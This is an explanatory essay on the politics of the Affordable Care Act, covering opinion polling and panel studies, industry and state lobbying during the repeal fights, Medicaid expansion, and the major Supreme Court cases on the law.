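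The survey also asked people to rate, on a five-point scale, how important health care would be to their vote. From the published coefficients, we can calculate that its importance rose by about 0.3 points for strong Democrats in 2018 and fell by almost 0.6 for strong Republicans. In earlier years, opposition to the ACA had given Republicans a reason to vote on health care, but in 2018 the issue motivated mainly the law's supporters. The paper's explanation is that the repeal effort backfired, although Republicans might also have lost interest because the effort had failed or because their candidates had begun to talk about something else.

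### How far the panel supports the theory

The study's main weakness is that it measures the threat only by the year of the interview. Anything else that changed opinions of the ACA between the 2016 and 2018 interviews would look like an effect of the threat. For example, people had lived with the new insurance for two more years, and a president many of them disliked was attacking the law. Every respondent faced the same threat, so the study had no unthreatened group for comparison.

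The study found no substantial change in attitudes to Social Security spending or immigration after the 2016 election. This makes a general shift in political mood less likely, but does not exclude other causes specific to health care. In versions of the model that compared each person only with themselves, the estimated effects were generally smaller but in the same direction.

The data do not support the objection that Republicans' ratings rose more only because many Democrats were already near the top of the scale. Before 2016, a large proportion of Democrats rated the law at 5 or lower, so their ratings had plenty of room to rise. A model designed for scales with an upper limit gave very similar results.

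People also dropped out over the eight years. Only 44% of the original participants answered all five waves, and 58% answered in both 2010 and 2018. By 2016, 45% of the people who were uninsured at the start had dropped out, compared with 37% of those who were insured. Weighting can correct for this difference if the people who stayed resemble those who left. But the uninsured had the most to gain from the law, so their higher dropout rate is unfortunate.

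The panel does not show whether salience or loss aversion was responsible. A threat would increase support under either explanation, and the survey did not directly measure how much people thought about the law or feared losing it. The panel also does not explain how voters recognise a serious threat. House Republicans held dozens of repeal votes under Obama, but opinion continued to follow party lines.

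The 2018 interviews took place more than a year after the Senate rejected the "skinny" bill, so they can't show that a change in public opinion caused that vote. Senators may, however, have anticipated such a change.

Despite these problems, the theory explains the pattern better than benefits or party loyalty alone. Approval did not rise in 2014, as it should have if benefits were enough, and Republicans moved towards the law in 2018 despite their party loyalty. Mettler and colleagues do not expect many other laws to benefit in the same way, because the ACA combined a basic need with years of prominent conflict. They note that well-organised interests usually weaken regulation quietly, while officials work out the technical rules, as happened to the Dodd–Frank financial law passed after the 2008 crisis. When this happens, voters may not notice the threat and so cannot react to it.

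### Approval from 2017 to 2026

KFF's polls cover a longer period than the panel, but they do not follow the same people over time. The table shows the percentage of adults with a favourable view of the ACA. The figures up to 2025 come from Brookings, and those for 2026 come from KFF's *5 Charts About Public Opinion on the Affordable Care Act* (2024, updated January 2026).

| Date | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
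|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2010 | 42% | 69% | 34% | 11% |
| October 2014 | 36% | 59% | – | – |
| October 2017 | 51% | 77% | 53% | 22% |
| March 2023 | 62% | – | – | – |
| September 2025 | 64% | 94% | 64% | 36% |
| Early 2026 | 58% | 91% | 62% | 23% at most |

The timing of the first rise fits the theory that the threat of losing coverage increased support for the law. KFF's *Tracking the Public's Views on the ACA* (2026) describes the shift after the failed repeal effort as the most notable in the series, and more people have viewed the law favourably than unfavourably since 2017. But according to Brookings, the repeal effort also gave Democrats a chance to defend the law wholeheartedly. That could have changed opinion even if voters had no particular aversion to losses.

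The second large rise is harder for the theory to explain. Approval rose from around 50% to 62% by March 2023, although Democrats had held the presidency since early 2021 and could block repeal. Under the theory, party loyalty should have overridden the effect of benefits, as it had before 2017, because the parties were deeply divided and there was little threat of repeal. Brookings attributes the rise to the pandemic and the enhanced credits, which made exchange plans cheaper and helped roughly double enrolment. Support may therefore rise without a serious threat if a benefit becomes generous enough, or if an emergency makes people value it more.

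In 2025 the law was under threat again. KFF (2025) reported in June that the ACA and Medicaid were both at record popularity as Congress debated cutting them. In September, 64% of the public viewed the ACA favourably. Among Republicans the figure was 36%, about five times the proportion in 2012.

Republican opinion then became less favourable again. In early 2026, 77% of Republicans viewed the ACA unfavourably, so at most 23% viewed it favourably, about the same share as in October 2017. Democrats' and independents' views hardly changed, so Republicans account for most of the national drop from 64% to 58%. The fall among Republicans is too large to be sampling error alone, since their margin of error was six points in a KFF poll of similar size that April.

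Support for the enhanced credits shows a similar split. In SSRS's *KFF Health Tracking Poll*, 59% of Republicans wanted Congress to extend the credits in September 2025. By early November, during a government shutdown over the issue, only half did, while about three-quarters of the whole public still wanted an extension (KFF, 2025).

This is nearly the opposite of what happened in 2018. If people are loss-averse, Republican support should have risen as the loss approached, especially since so many Republicans buy their own insurance. One possible reason for the difference is that the shutdown turned the credits into a test of party loyalty. In 2017, Republican leaders disagreed publicly about what to do, so their voters could dislike a repeal bill without siding with the Democrats.

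Higher prices may also have hurt the law's reputation, since some people who had to pay more once the enhanced credits expired may have blamed the ACA rather than Congress. In KFF's January 2026 poll, 55% of adults said their health costs had risen over the past year. In 2022, KFF found that costs were by far the most common complaint among people who said the ACA had hurt them. The threat of losing benefits may remind people of what a law gives them, but once opponents have cut those benefits, the law gives people less and becomes easier to criticise.

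KFF's latest figure is the 58% from early 2026, but its October *Midterm Election Update* (2026) still describes opinion as generally favourable and divided by party.

The long-term change in opinion seems to extend beyond the law to the government's role in health coverage. In 2013, Gallup found that 42% of Americans thought the federal government was responsible for making sure everyone had health coverage. By the end of 2024, the figure was 62%. Brookings suggests that the ACA helped change people's view of what government should do. The law's influence is hard to separate from the pandemic's, and the 2013 figure may have been unusually low because the ACA's website failed that year. Still, a Pew survey in November 2025 found that 60% of lower-income Republicans and Republican-leaning independents thought the government had this responsibility, which is consistent with the panel's finding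 that income came to matter.

### Support for the law and support for Democrats

People who come to support a law do not necessarily support the party that passed it, though politicians have often assumed they will. Galvin and Thurston recall that in 1993 the Republican strategist William Kristol urged his party to defeat Clinton's health plan partly because he feared its success would make middle-class voters grateful to the Democrats for years.

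Galvin and Thurston think this fear, and the matching hope among Democrats, rests on weak evidence. A policy produces reliable votes only if people connect a benefit they like with the party responsible for it, then become attached to that party, and then regularly turn out to vote for it. People often don't make the connection because they know little about where a benefit comes from. Even when they do, they may not become attached to the party, because party loyalties usually form early in life and change slowly. A person's party more often determines what they think of a policy than the other way around.

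In June 2010, seven in ten adults knew that the ACA stopped insurers from refusing coverage because of a person's medical history. By February 2024, only 39% did, according to KFF. Yet 67% of adults, and about half of Republicans, said it was very important to keep the rule. Many people who valued the protection therefore did not know it came from the ACA and could not have credited the lawmakers who wrote it.

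Even people who know they have benefited may not switch parties. Lerman and McCabe found in 2017 that Republicans who gained insurance through the ACA were more likely to support the law, but not necessarily the Democratic Party. In the 2016 election, Trump tended to do well in areas where exchange enrolment had grown most. This does not show that the new enrollees voted for him, because poorer areas might have had both higher enrolment and more Trump voters for unrelated reasons. But there is little sign here that the law won Democrats votes. They also lost almost 1,000 state legislative seats over Obama's two terms.

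Social Security is a useful comparison because its constituency is so strong. In a 2010 survey of members of AARP, an organisation for older Americans, 95% said it was important for a candidate to promise to protect the programme. Galvin and Thurston point out that older people of both parties support Social Security, which has helped the programme last but has not led them to vote for Democrats. They suggest that lawmakers face a trade-off. Policies with the broadest support tend to have supporters in both parties, so they do little to strengthen one party. Policies that voters closely associate with one party are easier targets when the other takes power.

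Voters' lack of gratitude to the party that passed a law could even help the law survive. A Republican voter who wants to keep Medicaid can put more pressure on a Republican senator than a voter who has become a Democrat can. But a law still needs defenders in office. Galvin and Thurston conclude that Democrats neglected their party organisation because they expected good policies to win elections for them. Obama made a similar point after the 2016 election, telling David Axelrod that the ACA was helping many Trump voters but that Democrats were not "there on the ground" in their communities.

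Galvin and Thurston wrote before the 2018 election, and later evidence complicates their argument. Voters who do not reward a party for creating a benefit may still punish another party for trying to take it away. The panel's finding that health care mattered more to Democrats and less to Republicans in 2018 is consistent with this, though the panel measured stated priorities, not votes.

Polls from 2026 suggest that Democrats have an advantage on health care but have not won most people's trust. In January, 58% of adults viewed the ACA favourably, but KFF (2026) found that only 37% trusted Democrats more than Republicans to deal with health care costs, while 24% preferred Republicans and 30% trusted neither party. By October, KFF (2026) found that Democrats led Republicans on the same issue by almost two to one among voters. The questions about costs cover much more than the ACA, so they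 do not directly measure gratitude for it. The Democratic lead may come more from anger at the party in power, in which case it could shrink once Republicans are no longer making cuts.

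## Why insurers, hospitals and states defended the law

By 2017 hospitals, doctors, insurers and many state governments relied on money from the ACA, so they, like voters, stood to lose from repeal. Health providers, insurers and employers had helped to stop earlier reforms, and the political scientist Lawrence Brown called them the "axis of opposition". *Healthcare Reform Repeal Efforts in the United States in 2017* (Hoornbeek, Lanese and colleagues, 2018) describes how Democrats wrote the ACA to bring these groups new income, hoping for their support or at least their cooperation.

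### The bargains of 2009

In June 2009 the drug industry's main lobby, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), offered $80 billion in savings over ten years. It also promised a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for reform. According to the Los Angeles Times' *White House deal with drug firms draws flak*, the White House agreed in return to cap the industry's contribution at $80 billion. It also agreed not to require rebates on common drugs for patients enrolled in both Medicaid and Medicare, and told drug executives that a law allowing cheaper imports from Canada and Europe would probably be unnecessary.

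Nobody wrote the agreement down, and the people involved soon disagreed about its terms. PhRMA's president, Billy Tauzin, believed it ruled out government negotiation over Medicare's drug prices, while the White House said the subject had not explicitly come up. House Democrats did not feel bound by the deal. In their bill, they asked the industry for $140 billion and let the government negotiate Medicare prices, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Healthcare reform* (2009) reported.

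Three hospital associations announced their own agreement on July 8, accepting $155 billion less in Medicare and Medicaid payments over ten years, partly through smaller annual increases for inflation. The White House predicted in *Background on Today's Health Care Announcement* (2009) that hospitals would more than recover the money because they would bear less of the cost of treating uninsured people. *Biden Announces Deal with Hospitals to Cut Medicare, Medicaid Payments* (Reichard, 2009) reports that the agreement assumed that 95% of Americans would be insured, and that the cuts would take effect as more patients gained coverage. A hospital analyst quoted in KFF Health News' *Doctors, Hospitals, Insurers, Pharma Come Out Ahead With Health Bill* called hospitals "ultimately the winners" from the final bill, since much of the new spending would reach them.

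Insurers made no such deal. They stood to gain millions of new customers from the mandate and the tax credits, but they would have to accept sick applicants, and in 2009 they also faced possible competition from the public option.

In August 2009, insurers gave $86.2 million to the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, to oppose the bill. The money went through their trade association, America's Health Insurance Plans (AHIP). The Chamber did not have to name its donors, so the public learned about the payment only in November 2010, when Bloomberg traced it through tax records (Columbia Journalism Review, *The Chamber of Commerce, Front for Hated Industries*, 2010). The payment made up 40% of the Chamber's spending that year and was aimed particularly at the public option (ThinkAdvisor, *Insurers Raised $86 Million to Fight Public Option*, 2010).

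AHIP also advertised openly, and by late October it was running television ads in ten states to warn older people that they could lose benefits, according to KFF Health News' *AHIP, Chamber Of Commerce Ramp Up Opposition To Health Reform*.

After Reid dropped the public option, insurers were left with a law they had fought but could make money from. Investors seem to have thought so, since health insurers' shares rose by an average of 71% in the year before the final bill, according to KFF Health News. But the whole stock market was recovering from the financial crisis then, so only part of that rise can reflect the bill.

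### What each group stood to lose by 2017

Hospitals had the clearest interest in keeping the law. American hospitals must treat emergency patients who cannot pay, and the Medicaid expansion gave many of those patients insurance. Hoornbeek and colleagues cite an estimate that the expansion reduced the cost of unpaid care by $6.2 billion in the states that adopted it. They also cite an estimate that repeal would have cost hospitals at least $165 billion in revenue. Two hospital associations commissioned the study behind that second estimate, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

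Hospitals also had reason to worry because, in the 2009 agreement, they had accepted lower payments in exchange for more insured patients. If Congress took away the insurance but kept the lower payments, hospitals could end up worse off than if the ACA had never passed.

Insurers' interests were more divided. Many of the largest companies had left the exchanges by June 2017, as Nonprofit Quarterly (2017) noted. But insurers also run Medicaid and Medicare plans under contract to the government, and this business is much larger. *Private Power in Public Programs* reports that the two programmes paid private insurers more than half a trillion dollars in 2019 to cover 75 million people. Most of that money did not depend on the ACA, but a company with no exchange customers could still lose a great deal if Congress cut Medicaid.

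The insurers that remained on the exchanges cared most about cost-sharing payments. The ACA requires insurers to reduce deductibles and other charges for poorer exchange customers, and the government was reimbursing them for the cost. The payments came to billions of dollars, and President Trump had suggested several times that he might stop them.

Doctors had less obvious financial reasons to defend the law, because some gained patients while others complained about the cost of regulation. In 2010, conservative members of the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' organisation, rebelled against the individual mandate. But in a later survey cited by Hoornbeek and colleagues, only 15% of primary care doctors wanted full repeal, and 73% wanted smaller changes.

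### What the groups did in 2017

Hoornbeek and colleagues searched for public statements, including letters to Congress, testimony and press releases, that seven organisations made during the repeal debates. They found 95, counting a joint statement once for each organisation that signed it. The table shows when each statement was made and whether the researchers classed it as supporting or opposing the ACA.

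| Group | Position on the ACA | Dec 2016 – early March | House debate, March 7 – May 4 | Senate debate, May 5 – Sept 30 | Oct – Dec 2017 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Hospital Association | Support | 1 | 6 | 16 | 2 | 25 |
| American Medical Association | Support | 0 | 8 | 11 | 2 | 21 |
| Federation of American Hospitals (for-profit hospitals) | Support | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| AHIP (insurers) | Support | 1 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 12 |
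| Small Business Majority | Support | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 11 |
| National Federation of Independent Business | Oppose | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| US Chamber of Commerce | Oppose | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

Doctors and hospitals made 58 of the 95 statements, while the two groups that opposed the law made 14. The count covers only organisations' public statements, so it misses private meetings and campaign donations. It also gives a press release the same weight as testimony to Congress.

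The AMA, the American Hospital Association, the main nurses' association and AARP all opposed the House bill soon after Speaker Ryan published it in March, according to *Policy Feedback and the Politics of the Affordable Care Act* (Béland, Rocco and Waddan, 2019). Over the year, doctors and hospitals defended the Medicaid expansion, the mandate and the cost-sharing payments, which gave them paying patients, as well as the protections for people with existing illnesses. Hoornbeek and colleagues found no strong statements from them on the requirement that larger employers offer insurance, which made less difference to their income.

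Patient groups also opposed the bills, but no single organisation led them. J. Mario Molina, a former insurance executive, told reporters in June that nobody spoke for low-income patients the way AARP spoke for older people. The American Cancer Society, for example, disliked the bill but focused mainly on people with cancer.

The groups were most united in September, when the Senate considered Graham–Cassidy, the block-grant bill. On September 19 the American Medical Association (2017) wrote to Senate leaders opposing it and any other bill that would endanger insurance for tens of millions of people. Two insurer associations, AHIP and the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, announced their opposition the next day.

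On September 23 these three organisations joined two hospital associations and the family doctors' academy in a statement, which the American Hospital Association (2017) published. "The Senate should reject it," they wrote of the bill. They objected to its Medicaid cuts and weaker protections for sick people, and said states could not rebuild their insurance markets in little more than a year. No drug industry group signed the statement.

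### Whether insurers protected the law

Hoornbeek and colleagues write that, after an early statement on the mandate, AHIP "consistently opposed" the proposals to repeal or replace the ACA. Press reports from the time describe AHIP as more hesitant. The study's method explains some of the difference. The researchers classed a group as supporting the ACA if it opposed even one of the year's repeal bills, so AHIP's statement against Graham–Cassidy would have been enough to put it in that category.

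For most of the year before September, insurers stayed quiet or asked for their own payments. In January, AHIP gave a House committee ideas for keeping people insured without a mandate, as though its repeal were certain. In April, AHIP and Blue Cross warned President Trump and congressional leaders that uncertainty would drive insurers out of the market, but they wrote mostly about the cost-sharing payments. The Los Angeles Times' *Insurance CEOs haven’t been speaking up for Obamacare* (2017) called this "less than a full-throated defense" of the law.

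In May, AHIP wrote to the Senate asking for the same payments, according to Fierce Healthcare. The following month, insurers said they were staying out of the fight, according to KFF Health News' *Insurers Say They're Staying 'Above The Fray' In Health Care Fight* (2017).

Insurers objected strongly to one part of the Senate's Better Care bill in July. Senator Ted Cruz wanted to let companies sell plans that ignored many of the ACA's rules, as long as they also sold plans that followed them. Healthy people would have chosen the exempt plans, which would have been cheaper, and premiums would have risen for the sick people left in the others. In a joint letter with Blue Cross, AHIP (2017) called the proposal "simply unworkable in any form" and asked Senate leaders to remove it, not to reject the whole bill.

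The Better Care bill would also have settled the dispute over the cost-sharing payments, which insurers wanted. Humer and Abutaleb (2017) reported in *As Obamacare Repeal Falters, Insurers Start to Press on Subsidies* that insurers had new reason to worry about the payments when the bill ran into trouble.

Graham–Cassidy offered insurers less than any other repeal bill, and they opposed it the most clearly. Unlike earlier repeal bills, it would have kept the ACA's tax on health insurers (Insurance Journal, 2017). AHIP also warned that the bill could help spread "single payer" insurance, in which the government replaces private insurers.

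The claim that industry protected the ACA fits hospitals and doctors much better than insurers. Even for hospitals and doctors, it is hard to say how much difference the lobbying made. Both groups opposed the House repeal bill from the start, and the House passed it anyway. Hoornbeek and colleagues say their study was not designed to measure influence on the outcome.

Insurers may have helped the law more by doing little than by defending it. In 2009 they paid for a large campaign against the bill, but there is no sign that they paid for a similar one in favour of repeal in 2017. Republican leaders lacked the money and advertising that had strengthened the opposition eight years earlier.

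Hospitals were well organised and had a great deal at stake, but they had mixed results when they fought another set of cuts in 2025. States tax hospitals to raise their share of Medicaid's costs, which brings in matching federal money, and Republicans, who were determined to save money, wanted to restrict these taxes. *Patterns of Federal Lobbying by the Hospital Industry* reports that the American Hospital Association brought hundreds of hospital leaders to Washington. The House agreed to ban only new taxes, but hospitals lost in the Senate, whose version made many states lower the taxes they already had.

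### Governors and the Medicaid expansion

States that expanded Medicaid also had a financial interest in the law. The federal government paid for almost all of the expansion, and the spending helped local economies and relieved state budgets. For example, a state that had been paying for uninsured people's mental health care could now charge most of the cost to Medicaid.

At the start of 2017, 16 of the states that had expanded Medicaid had Republican governors, according to Béland and colleagues, and 21 Republican senators represented those states. In a KFF poll, 87% of people in those states said it was important to keep the extra federal money.

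Several Republican governors publicly opposed the cuts, including John Kasich of Ohio, Rick Snyder of Michigan and Brian Sandoval of Nevada. The Medicaid directors of all 50 states also objected to Graham–Cassidy, including those in states that had refused the expansion. The bill would have capped federal spending per person throughout Medicaid, so every state would have had to cover the difference if costs rose faster than the cap. The consulting firm Avalere estimated that 34 states would lose federal funding by 2026, though a left-leaning think tank paid for its analysis.

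Governors had some influence on senators from their own party. After the House passed its bill, Lisa Murkowski of Alaska and Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia, whose states had both expanded Medicaid, told Mitch McConnell that they opposed ending the expansion.

But senators split by ideology in the July 25 vote to open debate, and Béland and colleagues conclude that the interests of expansion states were not strong enough to keep repeal off the agenda. Capito and Dean Heller of Nevada both voted yes. Heller later sponsored Graham–Cassidy, even though Nevada's governor, Sandoval, was defending the expansion. Governors, unlike senators, would have had to raise taxes or cut services to replace the lost money.

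Voting to open debate did not commit senators to a particular bill, though. Capito and Heller both voted against the repeal-only bill the next day, so concern for their states may have affected which bills they would accept.

### Ballot measures and trigger laws

At the end of 2016, 19 states had not expanded Medicaid. By July 2023, nine of them had agreed to do so, leaving the ten that Scheffler counts. In seven of the nine, voters approved expansion by ballot measure: Maine in 2017; Idaho, Nebraska and Utah in 2018; Missouri and Oklahoma in 2020; and South Dakota in 2022. All except Maine reliably vote Republican for president.

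A ballot measure lets Republicans who like Medicaid expansion vote for it without voting for Democrats. But some states, including Texas and Georgia, don't let citizens put a new law on the ballot, so supporters there have to persuade the legislature.

Some states were willing to expand Medicaid only if they could later withdraw. Arkansas, Indiana and Virginia, among others, passed "trigger laws" that end the expansion if the federal government reduces its share of the cost. Legislators wanted to avoid being left to pay if Congress attracted states with generous funding and later cut it.

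These trigger laws could make the expansion either harder or easier to dismantle. In a state with a trigger, even a modest cut in the federal share could end coverage for everyone who gained it through the expansion, so governors and hospitals there have a strong reason to fight small cuts as well as full repeal. But the laws would also let Congress end coverage in several states without voting to abolish it, and voters might not know whether to blame Congress or their state.

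### Why other states refused

Cost doesn't easily explain why states refused to expand Medicaid. When Congress created the programme in 1965, states had to set it up from scratch and spend much more of their own money than the ACA would later require. Béland and colleagues note that all but two had joined by January 1970. Yet 19 states had still not accepted the ACA's expansion almost three years after it began. Hospitals in those states had to accept the payment cuts from the 2009 agreement without getting the new Medicaid patients.

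The main difference was party control. The Supreme Court's 2012 ruling let states refuse the law's Medicaid money, and by then Republicans controlled many more states. They had gained six governorships and more than 600 state legislative seats in the 2010 elections, when opposition to the ACA motivated many conservative voters. Officials who had just won office with these voters' support had good reason to fear a backlash if they accepted the money.

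Business groups could not always persuade Republican governors to expand Medicaid. Some state chambers of commerce supported the expansion because it would help the local economy. But conservative networks such as Americans for Prosperity and the American Legislative Exchange Council, which promotes model bills to state legislators, pressed the governors to refuse.

Race also seems to have affected which states expanded Medicaid. Béland and colleagues cite research by Grogan and Park, who found that states with large Black populations were significantly less likely to expand the program, especially where few white residents supported expansion. Opponents often described Medicaid as "welfare" rather than health insurance.

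Louisiana shows how much the party in power could matter. The state refused to expand Medicaid until John Bel Edwards, a Democrat, became governor in January 2016 and went ahead with it. Louisiana's hospitals and poor residents had much the same interests before and after the election. One state can't prove this, since the voters who elected Edwards might also have become more favourable to Medicaid.

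Many states also declined to run their own exchanges, and only 17 had fully taken over running one by the end of 2016. This did less harm, because people in the other states could still get tax credits through an exchange run by the federal government. It was also an easier way for state politicians to show their opposition. But it left fewer state officials with a reason to make the exchanges succeed or to defend them later.

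Party loyalty was weaker among Republican governors whose states had already expanded Medicaid. Ending the expansion would have taken insurance away from people who had it, rather than just giving up a possible gain, as refusing it did. But governors such as Kasich may have been less hostile to the law to begin with, which would explain why they accepted the money and later defended the law.

### When a former opponent becomes a defender

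Organised groups seem to come round to a law mainly after they start receiving money from it. In 2009 insurers paid for advertising against the ACA even though they could already see that it would bring them customers. Other groups also became more supportive over time. The Chamber of Commerce fought the law vigorously until 2014, when the law's main benefits began and the Chamber's president suggested that it was here to stay. In 2017 the Chamber still opposed the ACA, but it joined insurers and hospitals in asking Congress to continue the cost-sharing payments.

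Even a group that profits from a law will compare it with what opponents offer. Insurers had less reason to resist a repeal bill that abolished their tax and secured their payments. Hospitals had more reason to resist because the 2017 bills threatened their main gain from the ACA and offered little to replace it. Opponents may therefore be able to stop an industry from resisting if they protect its income while cutting other parts of the law.

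Beliefs and party ties can also outweigh money, or change how a group understands its interests. Two groups that speak for small firms took opposite sides on the ACA. The National Federation of Independent Business opposed it, emphasising the cost of insurance and regulation. The Small Business Majority, which leans liberal, defended it and emphasised that small firms' owners and workers could now buy insurance for themselves.

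Hoornbeek and colleagues were also surprised to find no evidence that the Small Business Majority opposed the requirement for employers to offer insurance. The exemption for firms with fewer than 50 full-time workers makes this less surprising, but it cannot explain why the National Federation did oppose the requirement. The researchers suggest that groups may accept provisions they dislike to protect a law they support overall, or to stay on good terms with a party that can help them in other ways.

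A group may support only the parts of a law that benefit it. Hoornbeek and colleagues warn that opponents could therefore unravel a law through "a thousand cuts". Congress can also undo a provision that these groups do support. Doctors, hospitals and insurers all defended the individual mandate in 2017, but Congress abolished its penalty that December.

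## How the law fared in the courts

Opponents who could not repeal the ACA in Congress could still try to persuade five of the nine Supreme Court justices. Justices hold office for life, so voters, hospitals and governors have much less influence over them than over senators. Five major cases on the law reached the Court between 2012 and 2025. In two of them, the challengers asked the Court to strike down the whole Act.

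### The mandate and Medicaid, 2012

State attorneys general filed the first big lawsuit minutes after Obama signed the law, according to Highsmith's *Partisan Constitutionalism*, a study of how the Republican Party supported the legal challenges. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2018) reports that thirteen states sued at once and thirteen more joined later. Several individuals and the small-business association for which the case is named also joined the suit.

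The federal government has only the powers that the Constitution lists, including the power to regulate commerce between states. The challengers argued that this power let Congress regulate people who were already buying something, but not order them to start. If Congress could make people buy insurance, they said, it could make them buy broccoli. They also objected to the Medicaid expansion, because a state that refused it could lose the federal money for its existing Medicaid programme.

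The case also raised the question of severability, which is whether the rest of a law remains in force when a court strikes down one part. Congress did not include a clause in the ACA telling courts to keep the rest. The trial judge in Florida ruled that the mandate was unconstitutional and could not be separated from the other provisions, so he declared the entire Act invalid. An appeals court agreed with him about the mandate but left the rest of the Act in place.

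In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), the Supreme Court upheld the mandate by five votes to four. Chief Justice Roberts agreed with the four other conservatives that Congress's power to regulate commerce did not cover the mandate. But he joined the four liberals in treating the penalty as a tax, which Congress was allowed to impose, because it raised revenue as any tax does. The four dissenters would have struck down the whole Act.

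The states won on Medicaid by a larger margin, seven votes to two, with the liberals Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan siding with Roberts, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2012). Roberts called the threat to states' existing funds "a gun to the head". The remedy was narrow. The federal government could not take away a state's existing Medicaid money for refusing the expansion, but it could still offer the new money to any state that wanted it.

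Days after the ruling, CBS News reported that Roberts had first sided with the justices who wanted to strike down the mandate and later changed his mind. It attributed the change partly to warnings from politicians and journalists that such a ruling would damage the Court. Highsmith, who was working in Obama's White House during the case, concludes that if the report is accurate, the pressure decided the outcome. That is a strong conclusion to rest on one account from unnamed sources, and prominent conservatives were also pressing Roberts in those weeks to hold firm. Roberts gave another explanation in his opinion, writing that judges should strike down an Act of Congress only when it clearly exceeds Congress's powers.

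### Four words about the exchanges, 2015

One passage of the ACA offers the premium tax credit to people who enrol through an exchange "established by the State". By 2015, 34 states were using the federal exchange instead. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had ruled that people in those states could also have the credit. Four Virginians who did not want to buy insurance sued to overturn this rule.

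The challengers had to show that the rule harmed them, even though it offered them a tax credit. Their argument depended on an exemption from the mandate for people whose insurance would cost more than 8% of their income. If a plan costs 10% of someone's income and the credit lowers that to 5%, the person loses the exemption and must buy insurance or pay the penalty.

Oberlander and Patashnik (2015) put the number of people at risk at 6.4 million in *Conservatives worry that Obamacare is a ‘super-statute.’ It isn’t quite one yet*. Highsmith's figure of 7.5 million is the number of people who had signed up for 2015 and qualified for the credit.

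The Court ruled for the government by six votes to three. According to Justia's *King v. Burwell* (2015), Roberts conceded that the challengers' arguments from plain meaning were strong. But the Act requires the federal government to set up "such Exchange" when a state does not, which suggests that Congress saw the two kinds as equivalent. Roberts found the text ambiguous, so he asked which reading suited the rest of the law. Without the credits, so many people would be exempt from the mandate that it would have little effect, leaving only the rules for insurers, which could set off a death spiral in every state that used the federal exchange. He wrote that Congress passed the Act "to improve health insurance markets, not to destroy them" (quoted in Lempert, 2015). Antonin Scalia, dissenting with Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, thought the four words were perfectly clear.

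Roberts could have reached the same result by deferring to the IRS, as the appeals court had done. He refused because he thought Congress would not have left such an important question to an agency with no expertise in health insurance. His approach protected the law more than deference would have, because a later president could have told the IRS to change its reading of the words, while only Congress or the Court can change the Court's reading.

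### The money owed to insurers, 2020

In *Maine Community Health Options v. United States*, insurers sued to enforce the ACA's promise to cover part of their losses if they set their prices too low in the exchanges' first three years. After the law passed, Congress barred the health department from using its general funds for these payments, and about $12 billion went unpaid.

The Court held by eight votes to one that the government had to pay, because the ACA had created a debt and Congress had not cancelled it by withholding the money. The ruling came too late for many of the small non-profit insurers that the law had helped to create. Scheffler notes that these insurers have virtually disappeared.

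### The mandate without a penalty, 2021

After Congress reduced the mandate's penalty to zero, Texas and 17 other states sued, and two individuals later joined them. The Supreme Court had upheld the mandate in 2012 as a use of Congress's power to tax. The plaintiffs argued that a penalty of zero raises no revenue and so cannot be a tax, which left the mandate with no basis in the Constitution. They then argued that the mandate could not be severed from the rest of the ACA, so the whole law had to be struck down.

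Many legal scholars thought this argument absurd. The Congress that abolished the penalty left the rest of the ACA in force, which is good evidence that it thought the law could work without an enforceable mandate. But in December 2018 a federal judge in Texas accepted the argument and declared the entire Act invalid, though he suspended his ruling during the appeal. The appeals court agreed that the mandate was unconstitutional and told him to reconsider more carefully which other provisions depended on it.

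The Trump administration, which would normally have defended the statute, took the challengers' side. California, 15 other states and the District of Columbia stepped in to defend it, and the House of Representatives joined them on appeal. In February 2021 the new Biden administration told the justices that the government had changed its position (Howe 2021, *Court again leaves Affordable Care Act in place*).

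In *California v. Texas* (2021), the Supreme Court dismissed the case by seven votes to two because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the mandate was constitutional. To have standing in federal court, a plaintiff must have suffered an injury that the defendant's allegedly unlawful conduct caused and that a court can remedy. The two individual plaintiffs had spent money on insurance, but the government could not punish them for not buying it. The states argued that the mandate was driving more people into Medicaid. Justice Breyer replied for the majority that a mandate without a penalty was unlikely to make people sign up for benefits they would otherwise have refused. The states' other costs came from parts of the ACA whose legality nobody had questioned.

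Alito (2021) wrote in dissent that the Court had again "found a way to protect the ACA". He pointed out that the 18 states employed more than a million people and that the law's requirements for employers cost them money. He argued that the states could sue over those requirements if they were inseverable from an unlawful mandate. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Dismisses Challenge to the Affordable Care Act* (2021) notes that the majority declined to consider this theory because the parties had not properly raised it. A future challenger could therefore try it, although the ruling makes any new suit against the mandate much harder.

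### Preventive care, 2025

The ACA requires most insurers to cover certain preventive services for free, including those recommended by a panel of outside experts, the US Preventive Services Task Force. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management*, a Christian-owned business in Texas and other plaintiffs objected to paying for drugs that prevent HIV infection. They argued that the panel's members held so much power that the Constitution required the president to nominate and the Senate to confirm them. If they had won, insurers could have started charging for many of the services that the panel had recommended since 2010.

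The Court rejected the challenge 6–3. Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that the health secretary could dismiss the members and block their recommendations, so they were subordinate officials whom the secretary could appoint. The requirement survived, but the ruling confirmed that a hostile secretary would have a lot of control over what it covers.

Religious employers had more success against the rule that insurance must cover contraception. According to Scheffler, the *Hobby Lobby* (2014) and *Little Sisters of the Poor* (2020) rulings widened the exemptions, and tens of thousands of women have lost free contraceptive services.

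### How passage by one party fed the lawsuits

In 2010 most experts thought the case against the mandate was close to frivolous. Highsmith argues that the Republican Party made it respectable. State attorneys general supplied lawyers and plaintiffs, while members of Congress held hearings and filed briefs. Politicians turned an obscure theory about "inactivity" into an argument about freedom that anyone could follow. Judges also took the party's support as a sign that the case was important. A law with many Republican authors would have been less likely to attract this kind of opposition.

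The party-line vote may matter less than the division behind it. Highsmith mostly blames polarisation and divided government, which leaves a party that is weak in Washington in control of many states. Opponents brought similar lawsuits against nearly all of Obama's major initiatives, including regulations that Congress never voted on. Oberlander and Patashnik argue that passing a party-line law settles less, because the losing side has good reason to keep fighting.

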